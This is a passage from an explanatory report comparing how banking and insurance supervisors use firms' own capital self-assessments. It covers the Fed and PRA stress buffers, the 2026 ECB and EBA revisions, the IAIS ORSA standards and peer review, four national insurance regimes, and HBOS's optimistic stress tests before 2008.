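The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also starts from the ICAAP and sets a binding add-on, called Pillar 2A, for risks that the minimum capital requirement doesn't cover. It publishes its methods for assessing the main risks, so a bank can predict much of its add-on. On top of the legal buffers, the PRA can set a further buffer based on how much capital the bank would lose in a severe stress. The Bank of England runs its main stress test of the largest banks every other year, and smaller banks' own tests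 play a bigger part in setting their buffers.

Unlike the EBA, the PRA generally puts the extra capital for weak management in the buffer, usually at 10% to 40% of the common equity part of the binding requirement. For the example bank, with €9.5bn of binding requirements before any charge for weak controls, this would be roughly €0.5bn to €2.1bn. That may be much more than the €0.3bn in the example, but the bank could use it without breaching a binding requirement.

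In the United States, the Federal Reserve relies mainly on its own stress test to set extra capital for banks with at least $100bn of assets. Each test has four steps:

1. The Fed publishes a hypothetical recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables.
2. Banks submit detailed data on their loans, securities and income.
3. The Fed runs this data through its own models and projects each bank's losses, revenue and capital over nine quarters.
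4. It takes the largest fall in the bank's common equity ratio, adds four quarters of planned dividends, and sets the result as the bank's stress capital buffer, with a floor of 2.5%.

If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.4%. The buffer adds to the 4.5% minimum for common equity, so the bank needs a ratio of at least 7.9% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The largest banks also face a surcharge.

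Large US banks also write capital plans and run their own stress tests, which the Fed's examiners review, but those results do not set the buffer. A bank therefore cannot lower its requirement by choosing a mild scenario or favorable correlations, and the public can compare banks on the same test. But a common scenario may miss a risk specific to one bank, which self-assessment is supposed to catch. For example, a recession scenario in which interest rates fall does little to expose the weakness of a bank that would lose heavily if rates rose.

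Banks have also complained that they cannot see the models that determine their capital, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed over it. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on its scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers unchanged until 2027 so it could consider the responses first. Publication would help outsiders find errors, but it could help banks arrange their portfolios to do well in the test.

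### What changed in Europe in 2026

The US debate concerned how much the supervisor should reveal. In Europe, supervisors spent 2026 clarifying which capital decisions belong to the bank.

Most banks aim to hold somewhat more capital than supervisors ask for, so that an ordinary bad year does not restrict their dividends or alarm investors. If the example bank aimed for €14.5bn, this margin would be the €0.7bn above its guidance. The ECB calls the extra capital a bank judges it needs above supervisory minimums a management buffer. On 26 June the ECB (2026) said it would clarify that this buffer is the bank's own view and not a supervisory requirement, and it published the revised guide in July.

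PwC Deutschland's *EZB überarbeitet ICAAP-Anforderungen* (2026) finds that the ECB's new text often replaces "is expected to" with "may" where it discusses the management buffer. The ECB also removed detailed instructions on the buffer from its clarification for banks. But Pillar 2 guidance remains, so a bank that sets itself a small management buffer must still answer to the supervisor if its capital falls below the guidance. PwC Deutschland notes that it is unclear how supervisors will treat a bank with little or no management buffer, or what part the buffer will play in the SREP.

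The EBA published its revised review guidelines on the same day in June, and they apply from 1 January 2027. The EBA (2026) says they are 30% shorter and keep the core structure of the SREP. For some small banks with stable, low risk, the maximum interval between full assessments rises from three years to five. The guidelines also give supervisors a common framework for moving to stronger measures when a bank does not fix a problem. Supervisors should judge whether the bank is able and willing to fix it, but they choose the measure, and no step is automatic.

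Another change stops an add-on from rising only because the capital rules have changed. New Basel rules limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. Suppose this limit raises the example bank's total from €100bn to €110bn. An add-on of 1.8% would rise from €1.8bn to €1.98bn, although the bank had taken no new risk. Under the guidelines, the supervisor holds the add-on at €1.8bn until it has reviewed the figure and removed any double counting.

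Banks wanted more simplification than this. Responding to the draft in February, the European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) called the revisions a positive step but asked supervisors to focus on how serious a risk is instead of how much documentation a bank produces. The request serves banks' interests, since documentation is expensive. But a supervisor who wants to replace a bank's €0.5bn estimate with €0.7bn needs to know how the bank reached its figure, and less documentation would make that harder to find out.

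## The international view: one standard for insurers, applied by national means

The ECB can set out detailed expectations because it supervises the euro area's largest banks itself, under one body of EU law. The IAIS doesn't supervise insurers itself; its members do, in more than 200 jurisdictions. Its Insurance Core Principles (ICPs) therefore describe what supervision should achieve and let each country choose how to achieve it.

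### The case for leaving the means open

If the IAIS told every country to pass an ORSA statute with a yearly deadline and a prescribed capital model, fifty legislatures would have to act in the United States, while Australia's supervisor could write the rule itself. A country with a dozen small insurers might lack the data to build such a model and the staff to check it.

The IAIS instead relies on proportionality. Each country adapts the standards to its own law and markets, and its supervisor examines risky insurers more closely than safe ones. A country may meet a standard without an explicit law if the supervisor can show that it follows the practice and those affected generally accept it. Having a law is normally not enough if the supervisor does not apply it.

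This flexibility makes countries harder to compare. Two supervisors can meet the same standard with very different ORSAs, so someone has to judge whether both achieve the intended outcome.

### Which parts count as requirements

The ICPs have three levels. The first is the principle, which states an aim in a sentence or so. ICP 16, for example, calls on the supervisor to make each insurer set up a framework for enterprise risk management. Under that principle are 16 standards, which a country must meet to be judged observant. The lowest level is guidance, which explains the standards and gives examples but creates no requirements. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" a weaker suggestion.

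Whether a provision appears in a standard or only in guidance can matter a great deal. Standard 16.14 requires insurers to look further ahead than the period normally used to set minimum capital, which is often one year. The familiar three-to-five-year horizon appears only in the guidance, as an example, so a supervisor that asked for two years could argue that it met the standard.

Even the standards do not bind insurers directly. Nearly all of those in ICP 16 begin "The supervisor requires", so an insurer has nothing to comply with until its own supervisor imposes the requirement.

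### What the ORSA standards ask for

The IAIS adopted the ICPs in October 2011 and revised ICP 16 in November 2019, according to the history in its *Insurance Core Principles and Common Framework* (2019). In December 2024 it revised three of the 16 standards in ICP 16, on counterparties, cash shortages and recovery plans, but did not change the six on the ORSA.

**Regular performance (16.10).** The insurer must perform an ORSA regularly to assess its risk management and its current and likely future solvency. The standard sets no interval, but the guidance suggests performing an ORSA often enough for it to stay useful to managers, and again after a significant change in risk. The guidance also recommends that the ORSA largely reflect how the insurer is structured and managed, which is close to the American view.

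**Responsibility (16.11).** The board and senior management must be responsible for the ORSA. In its guidance, the IAIS recommends that the board approve the process and oversee how managers carry it out. It also recommends that, where appropriate, an experienced and independent person from inside or outside the company validate the whole ORSA. Because this is guidance, a country can meet the standard without requiring validation.

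**Scope (16.12).** The insurer must list its material risks and connect them to the amount and quality of its financial resources. Supervisors also require tests of severe economic shocks and failing counterparties, but only "as necessary". The guidance suggests that groups test for contagion by assuming that one of their companies is in difficulty and working out the effect on the others. A group may also need to consider what would happen if it split up.

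**Capital (16.13).** The insurer must work out the total resources it needs for its plans and risk appetite, use the result in managing its risks, and judge the quality of its capital. Quality matters because supervisors let insurers count some kinds of debt as capital. Shareholders' money can absorb losses while the insurer stays in business, but debt that ranks behind policyholders' claims mostly helps policyholders after the insurer has failed.

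**Continuity (16.14).** The insurer must project its finances and analyse whether it could still meet its capital requirements in future. Take the insurer with $1,000m of capital and a need of $707m. Suppose the need grows by 15% a year as the company expands, while it retains $50m of profit a year:

| Year | Capital needed ($m) | Capital available ($m) | Margin ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 707 | 1,000 | 293 |
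| 1 | 813 | 1,050 | 237 |
| 2 | 935 | 1,100 | 165 |
| 3 | 1,075 | 1,150 | 75 |
| 4 | 1,237 | 1,200 | −37 |
| 5 | 1,422 | 1,250 | −172 |

The insurer passes comfortably today. It also passes on a three-year projection but fails on a five-year one, and the guidance allows either horizon.

**Supervisory review (16.16).** The supervisor must review the insurer's risk management, including the ORSA, and require improvements where necessary. Under the guidance, the supervisor should be able to order additional calculations and may set a standard stress test for a group of similar insurers. It may also impose further quantitative requirements, such as more capital, but only in appropriate circumstances and under a transparent framework. The IAIS warns that routine additions could undermine the consistency of standardised capital rules. Under Pillar 2, by contrast, an add-on is a normal result of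 the review. The IAIS gives supervisors more scope to act on an assessment than the US model act does, but expects them to impose extra requirements less often than bank supervisors do.

The revised Standard 16.15 now requires every insurer to evaluate in advance how it could recover from severe stress, and the insurer can base this evaluation on its ORSA. The supervisor must have a process for deciding which insurers need a full recovery plan. At a minimum, these include any insurer whose failure would threaten the financial system or disrupt a critical service.

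### What ComFrame adds for large international groups

The IAIS adopted ComFrame, its common framework for internationally active insurance groups, in November 2019. ComFrame mostly turns things that a supervisor may require of an ordinary insurer into things it must require of these groups:

| | Ordinary insurer | Internationally active group |
|---|---|---|
| Economic capital model | Encouraged where appropriate | Required |
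| Independent review | Recommended for the ORSA where appropriate | Required for the whole risk management framework, at least every three years |
| Tests of economic shocks and counterparties in the ORSA | As necessary | Required |
| Report on the risk of cash shortages | As necessary | Required at least yearly |
| Recovery plan | Depends on the supervisor's criteria | Required |

The group's own ORSA must also cover whether money can move between its companies. Suppose a group has $2bn more capital than it needs, but $1.5bn of that is held in a country whose supervisor could block transfers during a crisis. The group may then have only $0.5bn to rescue a company elsewhere, even though adding up capital across the group would show a $2bn surplus.

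FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, helped start the ComFrame project but came to doubt the need for a second layer. In the IAIS's *Compiled Comments from Members and Stakeholders* (2018), FINMA argued that the ICPs had improved so much since 2010 that they might already have closed the gap. It also questioned treating a group that operates in three countries differently from a competitor in two. The objection has force, because any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary and proportionality already lets a supervisor demand more from a complex group. But proportionality also lets a supervisor demand less, and without the minimum that ComFrame sets, the other countries where the group does business would have to accept that choice.

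### Do supervisors follow the standards?

The best evidence is the IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024). Supervisors from 67 authorities answered a questionnaire with 55 scored questions on the 16 standards and 10 open questions about their practices. The IAIS used the 2019 text and left out ComFrame.

The IAIS first applied numerical criteria to the supervisors' answers. Seven experts from six countries then did a desk review of the results and assigned the grades. They sent each authority a draft, received 292 comments, and accepted corrections supported by enough information.

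The table divides the results by membership of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and of the OECD. The FSB brings together the authorities of major economies and financial centres, while the OECD's members are mostly rich countries.

| Supervisors from | Observed ICP 16 | Largely | Partly | Not at all | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB members | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Other OECD members | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
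| Other countries | 1 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 34 |
| **All countries** | **5** | **42** | **19** | **1** | **67** |

The numbers in the first column are small partly because a supervisor counts as observing the principle only if it observes every standard that applies to it. If each supervisor had a 90% chance of observing any one standard, independently of the others, only about 19% would observe all 16.

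About 43 supervisors (64%) observed Standard 16.10, the basic duty to require an ORSA, and about 19 (28%) did not. The experts looked for the substance of an ORSA rather than the name, but several supervisors neither required insurers to assess themselves regularly nor stated that they expected it. Only one authority failed ICP 16 as a whole, so at least 18 others failed this standard but still received a passing or partial grade on the principle. The overall grade is therefore a poor measure of how widely self-assessment has spread.

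### How far to trust the answers

The peer review resembles an ORSA in that the party under assessment supplies the information. A supervisor has a reason to describe its own work favourably, and it has more reason to send corrections if its draft grade is low than if it is high.

This makes the unfavourable results more credible than the favourable ones. A supervisor gains little by falsely reporting that it has no ORSA requirement, so the 28% is probably not too high. The 64% is less certain, because experts can check in a desk review whether a rule exists but can't easily find out whether anyone reads the reports or questions a convenient assumption about correlation.

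Fewer than half of the eligible authorities took part. Participation ranged from a quarter of the members in Sub-Saharan Africa to all of those in North America, if the United States counts as one member, though only four US states answered. Australia, Britain and Switzerland took part, but Bermuda did not. If supervisors with weak regimes were less likely to respond, the share without an ORSA requirement is higher among all members than in the sample.

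Some answers to the open questions describe interventions. One supervisor in the Asia-Oceania region required more capital from insurers with serious weaknesses in governance and risk management. Another, in Western Europe, barred an insurer from paying dividends because it had not adequately explained its capital and access to cash. These cases show that some supervisors act on what they find, but not how often they do so.

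The review also did not examine insurers' ORSAs themselves or test whether insurers fail less often in countries that observe the standard. The IAIS cautions that the peer review cannot replace its more intensive assessments of individual countries.

### The insurers' objection: too much detail

Insurers complain that the IAIS promises to focus on outcomes but then describes the means at length. In the IAIS's *Public consultation comments on ICPs 8 15 16 and ERM related terms* (2018), one respondent called much of the guidance in ICP 16 "too granular" and proposed merging ICP 16 with ICP 8, which also covers risk management. In the comments on ComFrame, several trade associations opposed a yearly review of a group's risk management system. Two of them, the Institute of International Finance (IIF) and the Geneva Association, suggested a review at least once every five years.

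The IAIS replied in its *Summary of main comments received during the 2018 public consultation* (2019) that supervisors can tailor the requirements as long as they achieve the outcomes. It also conceded some details to commenters. Its draft would have made groups set limits on investments between their own companies, but several commenters objected that no single limit could suit every case, and the IAIS replaced the limits with criteria in the final text.

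A more serious worry is that guidance becomes binding in practice. A supervisor with few staff may copy it into national rules, and assessors may mark down a country that does not adopt it. Commenters raised this in the IAIS's *Summary of consultation comments on ICP Introduction, ICP 15, 16 Guidance* (2024). The IAIS answered that guidance offers recommendations and examples of good practice and "does not create new requirements". In its assessment method, the IAIS also instructs assessors not to grade countries on guidance.

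The peer review gives the commenters some support, however. In it, the IAIS encourages supervisors to have ORSAs validated and to make insurers consider how they would raise new capital after a loss, and both points come from guidance. These suggestions are not grades, but a supervisor that hopes for a better result next time has an obvious reason to turn them into rules.

Cutting the guidance would also have a drawback, because a supervisor introducing its first ORSA needs examples. Even the US insurers that defended flexibility in 2026 asked the NAIC for more examples.

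The IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft revisions to supervisory material* (2024) records the IIF's objection that the new text on recovery plans and failing insurers was "unduly prescriptive" and too close to a proposed EU law. The IAIS replied that it had drawn on many jurisdictions and struck "a fair balance" between international standards and local conditions.

The IIF is right that the new Standard 16.15 is more prescriptive. The old one left the means open, requiring insurers to evaluate recovery options only "as necessary". In the peer review, 30% did not observe it, the worst result of all 16 standards. The IAIS found that supervisors interpreted "as necessary" inconsistently, and responded by adding detail.

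## Four national versions: Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain

ICP 16 leaves much of an ORSA's design to national supervisors. Those in Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain can all demand more capital than the standard formula produces, but the rest of the design varies:

| | Bermuda | Switzerland | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rules under the Insurance Act 1978 | Insurance Supervision Ordinance, plus a circular | Prudential standard under the Insurance Act 1973 | Supervisor's rulebook |
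| Who files | Commercial insurers and groups | Insurers and groups, unless exempt | Insurers and groups | Insurers under the Solvency II rules, groups, and Lloyd's |
| Deadline | Four months after the financial year; five for groups | 31 January | Three months after the reporting period | Ten business days after finishing the assessment |
| Who answers for it | Signatories of a declaration on the whole return | Board approves the report | Board approves a declaration and the chief executive signs it | Board signs off |
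| Main figures | Insurer's own capital need, filed with the formula's | Capital in each scenario and year of the plan | Three-year projection, stress tests, capital used by each risk | Insurer's own capital need, compared with the legal requirement |
| Independent review | Not among the principles proposed in 2010 | No separate review; internal controls apply | At least every three years | No separate review; internal audit covers controls |

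### Bermuda: one return for the formula and the insurer's own view

Many Bermuda companies insure other insurers against hurricanes and earthquakes. Their supervisor, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), collects the self-assessment as part of a larger annual filing, the capital and solvency return. The BMA's *2024 Year end General Business Handbook* (2024) lists who must file the return: general insurers in Classes 3A, 3B and 4, life and other long-term insurers in Classes C, D and E, and insurance groups. Most captives belong to other classes and do not file it.

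The return contains the data used to calculate two capital figures. The enhanced capital requirement is required by law. The target capital level is 20% higher, so an insurer with a requirement of $800m has a target of $960m.

In Bermuda, an insurance company completes a commercial insurer's solvency self-assessment, and an insurance group completes a group solvency self-assessment. Under the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) document *2019 Year End Filing Requirements for Insurance Groups* (2019), a group files its self-assessment with the results of the standard formula or of an approved internal model, a catastrophe risk return, an assessment of operational risk, an actuary's opinion and a declaration. The BMA can therefore check one part of the return against another. For example, if the formula gives a capital need of $800m and the group's own estimate is $600m, the BMA can check whether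 the catastrophe return makes an optimistic assumption about hurricanes.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority proposed the company version in June 2010, in its *Consultation Paper on Commercial Insurer's Solvency Self Assessment*, which set out six principles. Directors and senior managers had a defined role, and the assessment had to cover all material risks, determine the financial resources the business needed, be forward-looking and be properly documented. The sixth principle was a use test, which required insurers to show that managers relied on the assessment when running the company.

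Because insurers file on a common schedule, the BMA can also compare them. It publishes a yearly report on catastrophe risk across the market, most recently *2024 Year End Bermuda Insurance Property and Casualty Market Catastrophe Risk* (2025). In a separate study, the BMA used long-term insurers' self-assessments to see how they manage the risk of running short of cash.

### Switzerland: a solvency test with consequences and an ORSA with more freedom

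Swiss insurers carry out two separate exercises. In the Swiss Solvency Test (SST), an insurer works out whether its capital would cover a very bad year. In the ORSA, it examines its whole business plan, including risks that the test may miss.

The result of the SST is a ratio:

SST ratio = capital available to bear risk ÷ target capital

Under Swiss law, an insurer's obligations depend on this ratio. Above 100%, the insurer is in the green zone and operates as normal. Between 33% and 100%, it has two months to give FINMA a plan that is very likely to bring the ratio back above 100% within two years of FINMA's approval. Below 33%, it must stop selling policies and wind up its business unless it can show FINMA an immediate remedy. FINMA also prescribes some of the scenarios, and an insurer needs its approval to use its own model.

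The insurer has much more freedom in the ORSA. Under FINMA's *Circular 2016/3 ORSA* (2015), it selects its own scenarios, decides which activities are material and defines its own categories of risk. The ordinance also requires the plan to cover the current year and at least two more, and at least one scenario to threaten the insurer's existence. The insurer calculates whether its capital is adequate in each year and scenario, on each measure it uses to run the business. For example, three years, four scenarios and two measures give 24 results.

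The board approves the report, and the insurer submits it to FINMA after finishing its business planning, and no later than 31 January of the plan's first year. The insurer must also judge in the report how useful the ORSA was as a management tool. A group files one report for the group and another for each insurer that FINMA supervises.

The Swiss parliament revised the insurance act in 2022, the government revised the ordinance in 2023, and both revisions took effect in January 2024 (FINMA 2024). FINMA then repealed 13 paragraphs of its ORSA circular, and the main duties are now in the ordinance. Insurers in FINMA's two lowest-risk categories had to file their first reports by 31 January 2026, though they can apply for an exemption.

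According to FINMA's online summary, *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, the supervisor reviews compliance with the ORSA rules every year. But it exercises its main powers over capital through the Swiss Solvency Test (SST). If an SST model is inadequate or omits a risk, FINMA can raise the target capital or reduce the capital that counts. In its *Circular 2024/1 Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2024), FINMA undertakes to make such adjustments only if they are material, and generally to notify insurers within six months of the filing deadline. It can also send back a deficient SST report for revision. An ORSA can still affect capital indirectly, by revealing a risk missing from the SST model.

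### Australia: a standing description, a yearly report and an outside check

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks and insurers and requires an ICAAP from both. *GPS 110 Capital Adequacy* (2023) is the binding standard for general insurers, which cover risks to property such as homes, cars and businesses. Life and health insurers have parallel standards.

APRA separates the description of the process from its results. The insurer describes the process in a standing document, the ICAAP summary statement, where it sets out its capital targets, how financially sound those targets should make it, its main assumptions, its stress-testing methods and the events that would make it review the process. The board approves the ICAAP at the start and whenever it changes significantly.

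The results appear in a yearly ICAAP report, due within three months of the end of the reporting period. The insurer projects its capital for three years, reports its stress tests and, where relevant, breaks down its use of capital by business activity, group company, region and type of risk. Australian insurers already provide a breakdown like the one that US life insurers called artificial in 2026.

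The insurer must also compare the year's outcome with the plan in its previous report. If it planned to hold 1.6 times the minimum and ended the year with 1.3 times, it must analyse the difference. With several years of these comparisons, a supervisor can see whether the insurer usually forecasts too optimistically.

At least every three years, qualified people who do not run the insurer's capital management must review whether the ICAAP is adequate and effective. The insurer's own employees can do this independent review. The next yearly report lists the reviewers' recommendations and what the insurer has done about them.

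Each report comes with a declaration that the board approves and the chief executive signs. It states whether the insurer managed its capital as the ICAAP describes, whether it has assessed its capital targets as adequate, and whether the report is accurate in all material respects. Unlike the American signature, the declaration therefore covers the insurer's conclusion as well as its process.

Under another standard, CPS 220, the board makes a separate risk management declaration each year on whether the insurer's wider systems for managing material risks are adequate and effective. A broken system for checking claims could prevent the board from making this declaration without qualification, even if it had not yet cost the insurer any capital.

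APRA can change how the formula applies to a single insurer, or add a supervisory adjustment to its capital requirement. The insurer must publish its capital as a multiple of the formula amount but must not disclose the adjustment. An insurer with $1,500m of capital, a formula amount of $1,000m and an adjustment of $200m would therefore publish a multiple of 1.5, although it has only 1.25 times what APRA requires.

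### Britain: what changed after the EU rules and what did not

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the Solvency II rules as domestic law and then revised them. The revised regime is called Solvency UK, and most of its changes to the ORSA rules took effect on 31 December 2024.

The substance of the ORSA is almost the same as before. Under the PRA's rules, an insurer still has to assess three things:

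- how much capital it needs overall, given its own risks, plans and tolerance for risk
- whether it will meet its legal capital requirements continuously
- how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the legal requirement

The third matters if, for example, the formula assumes that an insurer's business is well spread but all its customers live on one coast. The insurer must also take the ORSA into account in its strategic decisions, and repeat it "without delay following any significant change in its risk profile". Both duties come from the EU directive, and the PRA has not changed their wording since 2016.

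The reform mostly moved text and removed paperwork. An EU regulation had required firms to look ahead and to include certain contents in the report. The PRA copied these requirements into its own rulebook, so it can now change the details itself.

The inherited EU provision, *Article 312 Deadlines*, required insurers to file within two weeks of concluding their assessment, while the PRA now allows ten business days. These periods are normally the same length, but public holidays extend the new one. For an assessment that ends on Friday 18 December 2026, the old deadline would be 1 January and the new one is 6 January.

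In a larger change, the PRA's *Review of Solvency II reporting and disclosure phase 2* (2024) ended the regular supervisory report for all Solvency II firms. That report was a separate narrative document about the insurer's business, governance and risks. The ORSA report remains, and is now a more important source of explanation in the insurer's own words.

The PRA sets out its expectations in a supervisory statement, which is not binding. It expects evidence that the board signed off the assessment, and suggests that insurers keep a log of decisions and follow-up actions with a named person for each. It cites a three-to-five-year forecast as good practice, expects reverse stress tests, and wants an insurer that accepts a material risk to explain why. It also notes that good reports are often "not too long", which is what Shepherd and colleagues had asked for.

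The ORSA has since come to include more material. Since 30 June 2026, insurers have had to analyse how they could close down while still able to pay everyone, and Hymans Robertson's *Solvent exit planning for insurers* notes that they may include this analysis in the ORSA. In July the PRA consulted on changes to a 2015 statement about how far ahead general insurers should look. In the draft, *Solvency II* (2026), the PRA expects insurers to consider the uncertainty in their obligations until they have paid the last claim, including claims on policies they plan to sell over the next twelve months. This could matter for the insurer with $300m at risk on old liability policies. If those policies cover industrial diseases, claims may arrive for decades, but a one-year test counts only the bad news that could emerge in the first year.

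The PRA can set a capital add-on if an insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind its capital requirement. This gives British insurers, like banks under Pillar 2, a reason to understate the difference.

### One insurer doubles its hurricane exposure on 1 July

Suppose the insurer with the hurricane exposure sells many more policies on the same coast. On 1 July its possible hurricane loss doubles from $500m to $1,000m, while its possible losses from markets ($400m) and old liability claims ($300m) stay the same. If it still treats the three as unrelated, its capital need rises from $707m to

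√(1,000² + 400² + 300²) ≈ $1,118m

This time the insurer has $1,500m of capital, so it still passes its own test. Its financial year ends on 31 December, and it has already filed this year's self-assessment.

In Britain, the insurer must carry out a new ORSA without delay if it regards the change as significant. Its ORSA policy should already list the triggers for an extra assessment, and it would be hard to leave out a doubling of its largest risk. The rules set no maximum time for the assessment itself. If the insurer finishes on 14 August 2026, the report is due by 28 August.

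**Switzerland.** Insurers must notify FINMA immediately of any change in their risks that substantially reduces their SST ratio, and must include an approximate new calculation. If the insurer's own estimates are used in place of target capital, its ratio falls from 212% to 134%. The insurer is still in the green zone, but it has lost more than a third of its ratio and should notify FINMA in July. The ORSA is less urgent because, under FINMA's circular, a significant change "may" lead to a full or partial repeat. FINMA can also order an extra report. Otherwise, the new exposure appears in the report due by 31 January.

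**Australia.** An insurer must inform APRA "as soon as practicable" of a significant adverse change in its capital or its requirement, along with any remedy it plans and the timing. APRA's formula reacts more strongly than the insurer's own estimate because it adds the hurricane and the old claims together without any reduction. It allows for diversification only between that sum and the market loss, with a fixed correlation of 0.2. Leaving out the smaller charges, the requirement before the change is

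√(800² + 400² + 2 × 0.2 × 800 × 400) ≈ $963m

After the change, the 800 becomes 1,300 and the requirement rises to about $1,435m. An increase of almost half is clearly significant, and it leaves the insurer only $65m above the minimum. The insurer would also check whether the change triggered a review of its ICAAP. The yearly report, due by 31 March, would have to explain why the insurer used so much more capital than it had planned.

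**Bermuda.** Insurers send the BMA their self-assessment with the annual return, due by 30 April for a company and 31 May for a group. The BMA can ask questions sooner, but the annual filing is due whether or not the insurer reported the change in July. The return contains the insurer's own estimate, the new formula result and detailed catastrophe data, all of which the BMA can compare with other insurers' returns.

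| | First formal step | Full self-assessment due |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | New ORSA, without delay | 10 business days after the insurer finishes it |
| Switzerland | Notice with an approximate SST, immediately | 31 January, unless FINMA orders it sooner |
| Australia | Notice to APRA, as soon as practicable | 31 March |
| Bermuda | Annual return | 30 April, or 31 May for a group |

If the insurer had only $1,000m of capital, the consequences would be more serious. In Switzerland its ratio would fall to about 89%, and it would have two months to submit a recovery plan. If it had doubled its exposure by giving up reinsurance instead of selling policies, it would have needed FINMA's approval beforehand, because the change would take it out of the green zone. In Australia the insurer would fall far below the legal minimum. APRA requires notice of a prospective breach as well as an actual one,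 so the insurer should have contacted APRA while it was still planning the expansion.

### The choices that differ most

The British trigger depends on the insurer's judgement of its own risk profile. The Swiss and Australian duties to notify the supervisor depend largely on a capital figure, which is harder to dispute but can miss some dangers. If the new policies replaced an equal amount of business spread over several coasts, a crude formula might give almost the same figure, even though one storm could now hit every customer. An insurer using its own judgement should notice this, but could persuade itself that the change was not significant.

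The supervisors also want different things from the document. A British insurer explains how its risks differ from what the legal formula assumes, and an Australian one explains how its last plan turned out. The BMA gets material it can compare across the market, while FINMA gets the insurer's own scenarios and relies on the SST for comparable figures. But a Bermudian insurer may complete a standard schedule without much thought, and a Swiss insurer may choose scenarios that avoid its worst weakness.

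Earlier reporting is not necessarily more useful either. The scheduled Swiss, Australian and Bermudian reports would all arrive after the Atlantic hurricane season ends on 30 November, which is the first season in which the new policies could cause losses. The British report would arrive at the end of August, just before the usual peak, but by then the insurer would already have sold the policies, and reinsurance may be expensive or unavailable with storms forming. A rough calculation in July might help more than a polished report in August, provided that someone at the supervisor reads it and the insurer can still buy reinsurance.

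## The sceptical view: bank self-assessments before the 2008 crisis

In Britain, an insurer that doubles its hurricane exposure must carry out a new ORSA only if it considers the change significant. Sceptics expect firms to get such judgements wrong, and to make their worst mistakes just before a crisis.

In good years few borrowers default, so a bank's recent data make its loans look safe. The managers who lend the most report the highest profits and gain influence over the bank's view of its own risks. The bank's estimate of the capital it needs may therefore be lowest when it has taken on the most risk. Once losses arrive and capital runs short, a higher estimate could force the bank to cut its dividend or sell shares at a low price. The bank then has the strongest reason to understate its risks, at the time when its supervisor most needs to know about them.

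### Which banks had an ICAAP when the crisis came

Few banks had completed a full round of Pillar 2 by 2008. The British record comes mainly from two official reports. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) published *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* in 2011, and the two regulators that replaced it, the FCA and PRA, published *The failure of HBOS plc* in 2015. Basel II entered the FSA's rules on 1 January 2007, but HBOS and some other banks could put off much of the new regime for a year. HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) sent the FSA their first ICAAPs in early 2007, and the FSA began its reviews that summer. It gave HBOS a capital figure that applied from 1 January 2008, but never gave RBS a final one. Both banks failed in October 2008.

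EU law also brought Basel II to the euro area, and Germany introduced it in 2007. But a legal start date doesn't show that a supervisor had reviewed any particular bank's assessment. In the United States, the Basel II rule for the largest banks took effect in April 2008. Regulators published their guidance on the ICAAP on 31 July, less than seven weeks before Lehman Brothers failed.

Before then, British banks had assessed themselves in other ways, such as stress tests, which the FSA had been pressing them to improve for several years. The tests had no explicit link to a bank's capital requirement, which the FSA set by scoring the bank's risks and comparing the bank with its peers.

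### HBOS: property loans and optimistic tests

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. Property-related loans made up 75% to 80% of its lending to customers, and its managers considered them safe.

In January 2004 the FSA raised HBOS's capital requirement to 9.5% of risk-weighted assets, partly because the bank was growing quickly. That December it cut the requirement back to 9% in return for steps HBOS had taken or promised to take. It then kept the requirement at 9% for three years, while loans and other assets in the bank's Corporate Division grew from £82bn to £122bn.

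During those years the FSA did not review the quality of HBOS's loans or run stress tests of its own. It relied on the bank's senior managers to control risk, and many of HBOS's supervisors at the FSA were inexperienced. Between 2005 and 2007 HBOS spent £2.5bn buying back its own shares. The FSA agreed to the buybacks after HBOS presented a schedule showing that its capital would stay above target, but supervisors did not check the schedule's assumptions or ask what would happen if profits fell.

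In January 2005, the FSA asked HBOS to test its commercial property loans. HBOS hired consultants to estimate the likelihood of each scenario, and they put the chance of the scenario in which losses wiped out three years of profit at one in 5,000. In that scenario, 6.9% of companies became insolvent, compared with about 6% over three years in the recession of the early 1990s. HBOS was treating a scenario close to a recession its managers could remember as a once-in-5,000-years event. It planned no action for this scenario and took "some comfort" from the exercise.

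A 2007 test had a similar flaw. The Corporate Division relied heavily on the judgement of its own staff, including the people who had made the loans. They predicted that impairments (the losses a bank records on loans it no longer expects to recover in full) would rise by 31% in a severe downturn. The Retail Division, which relied more on statistical models, predicted a rise of 119% in the same downturn. Nobody seems to have questioned the gap, even though the Corporate Division's loans were generally riskier.

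HBOS also assumed it would cut lending quickly if conditions worsened. When they did, the Corporate Division kept lending, partly because managers feared stopping would damage the bank's reputation. The board heard in September 2008 that stress testing could "no longer be considered an academic exercise to satisfy the regulator". Within weeks, HBOS needed emergency funding from the Bank of England.

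At the time, the FSA considered HBOS's first ICAAP one of the better ones. Its capital figures can be worked out from the comparisons that the FCA and PRA give:

| | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| HBOS's own estimate | £20.1bn |
| Minimum under the Basel II formula | £22.3bn |
| FSA's guidance | £24.3bn |

HBOS concluded that it needed less capital than even the formula required. The FSA's figure was only a little higher. It was equivalent to 8.7% of risk-weighted assets on the old basis, so HBOS's requirement fell slightly even though the bank had become riskier.

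The FSA's guidance included £0.8bn for concentrated lending. It added nothing for HBOS's very large loans to single borrowers, the biggest of which was £2.3bn. If that borrower had defaulted and HBOS had recovered half the money, the £1.15bn loss would have exceeded the entire allowance.

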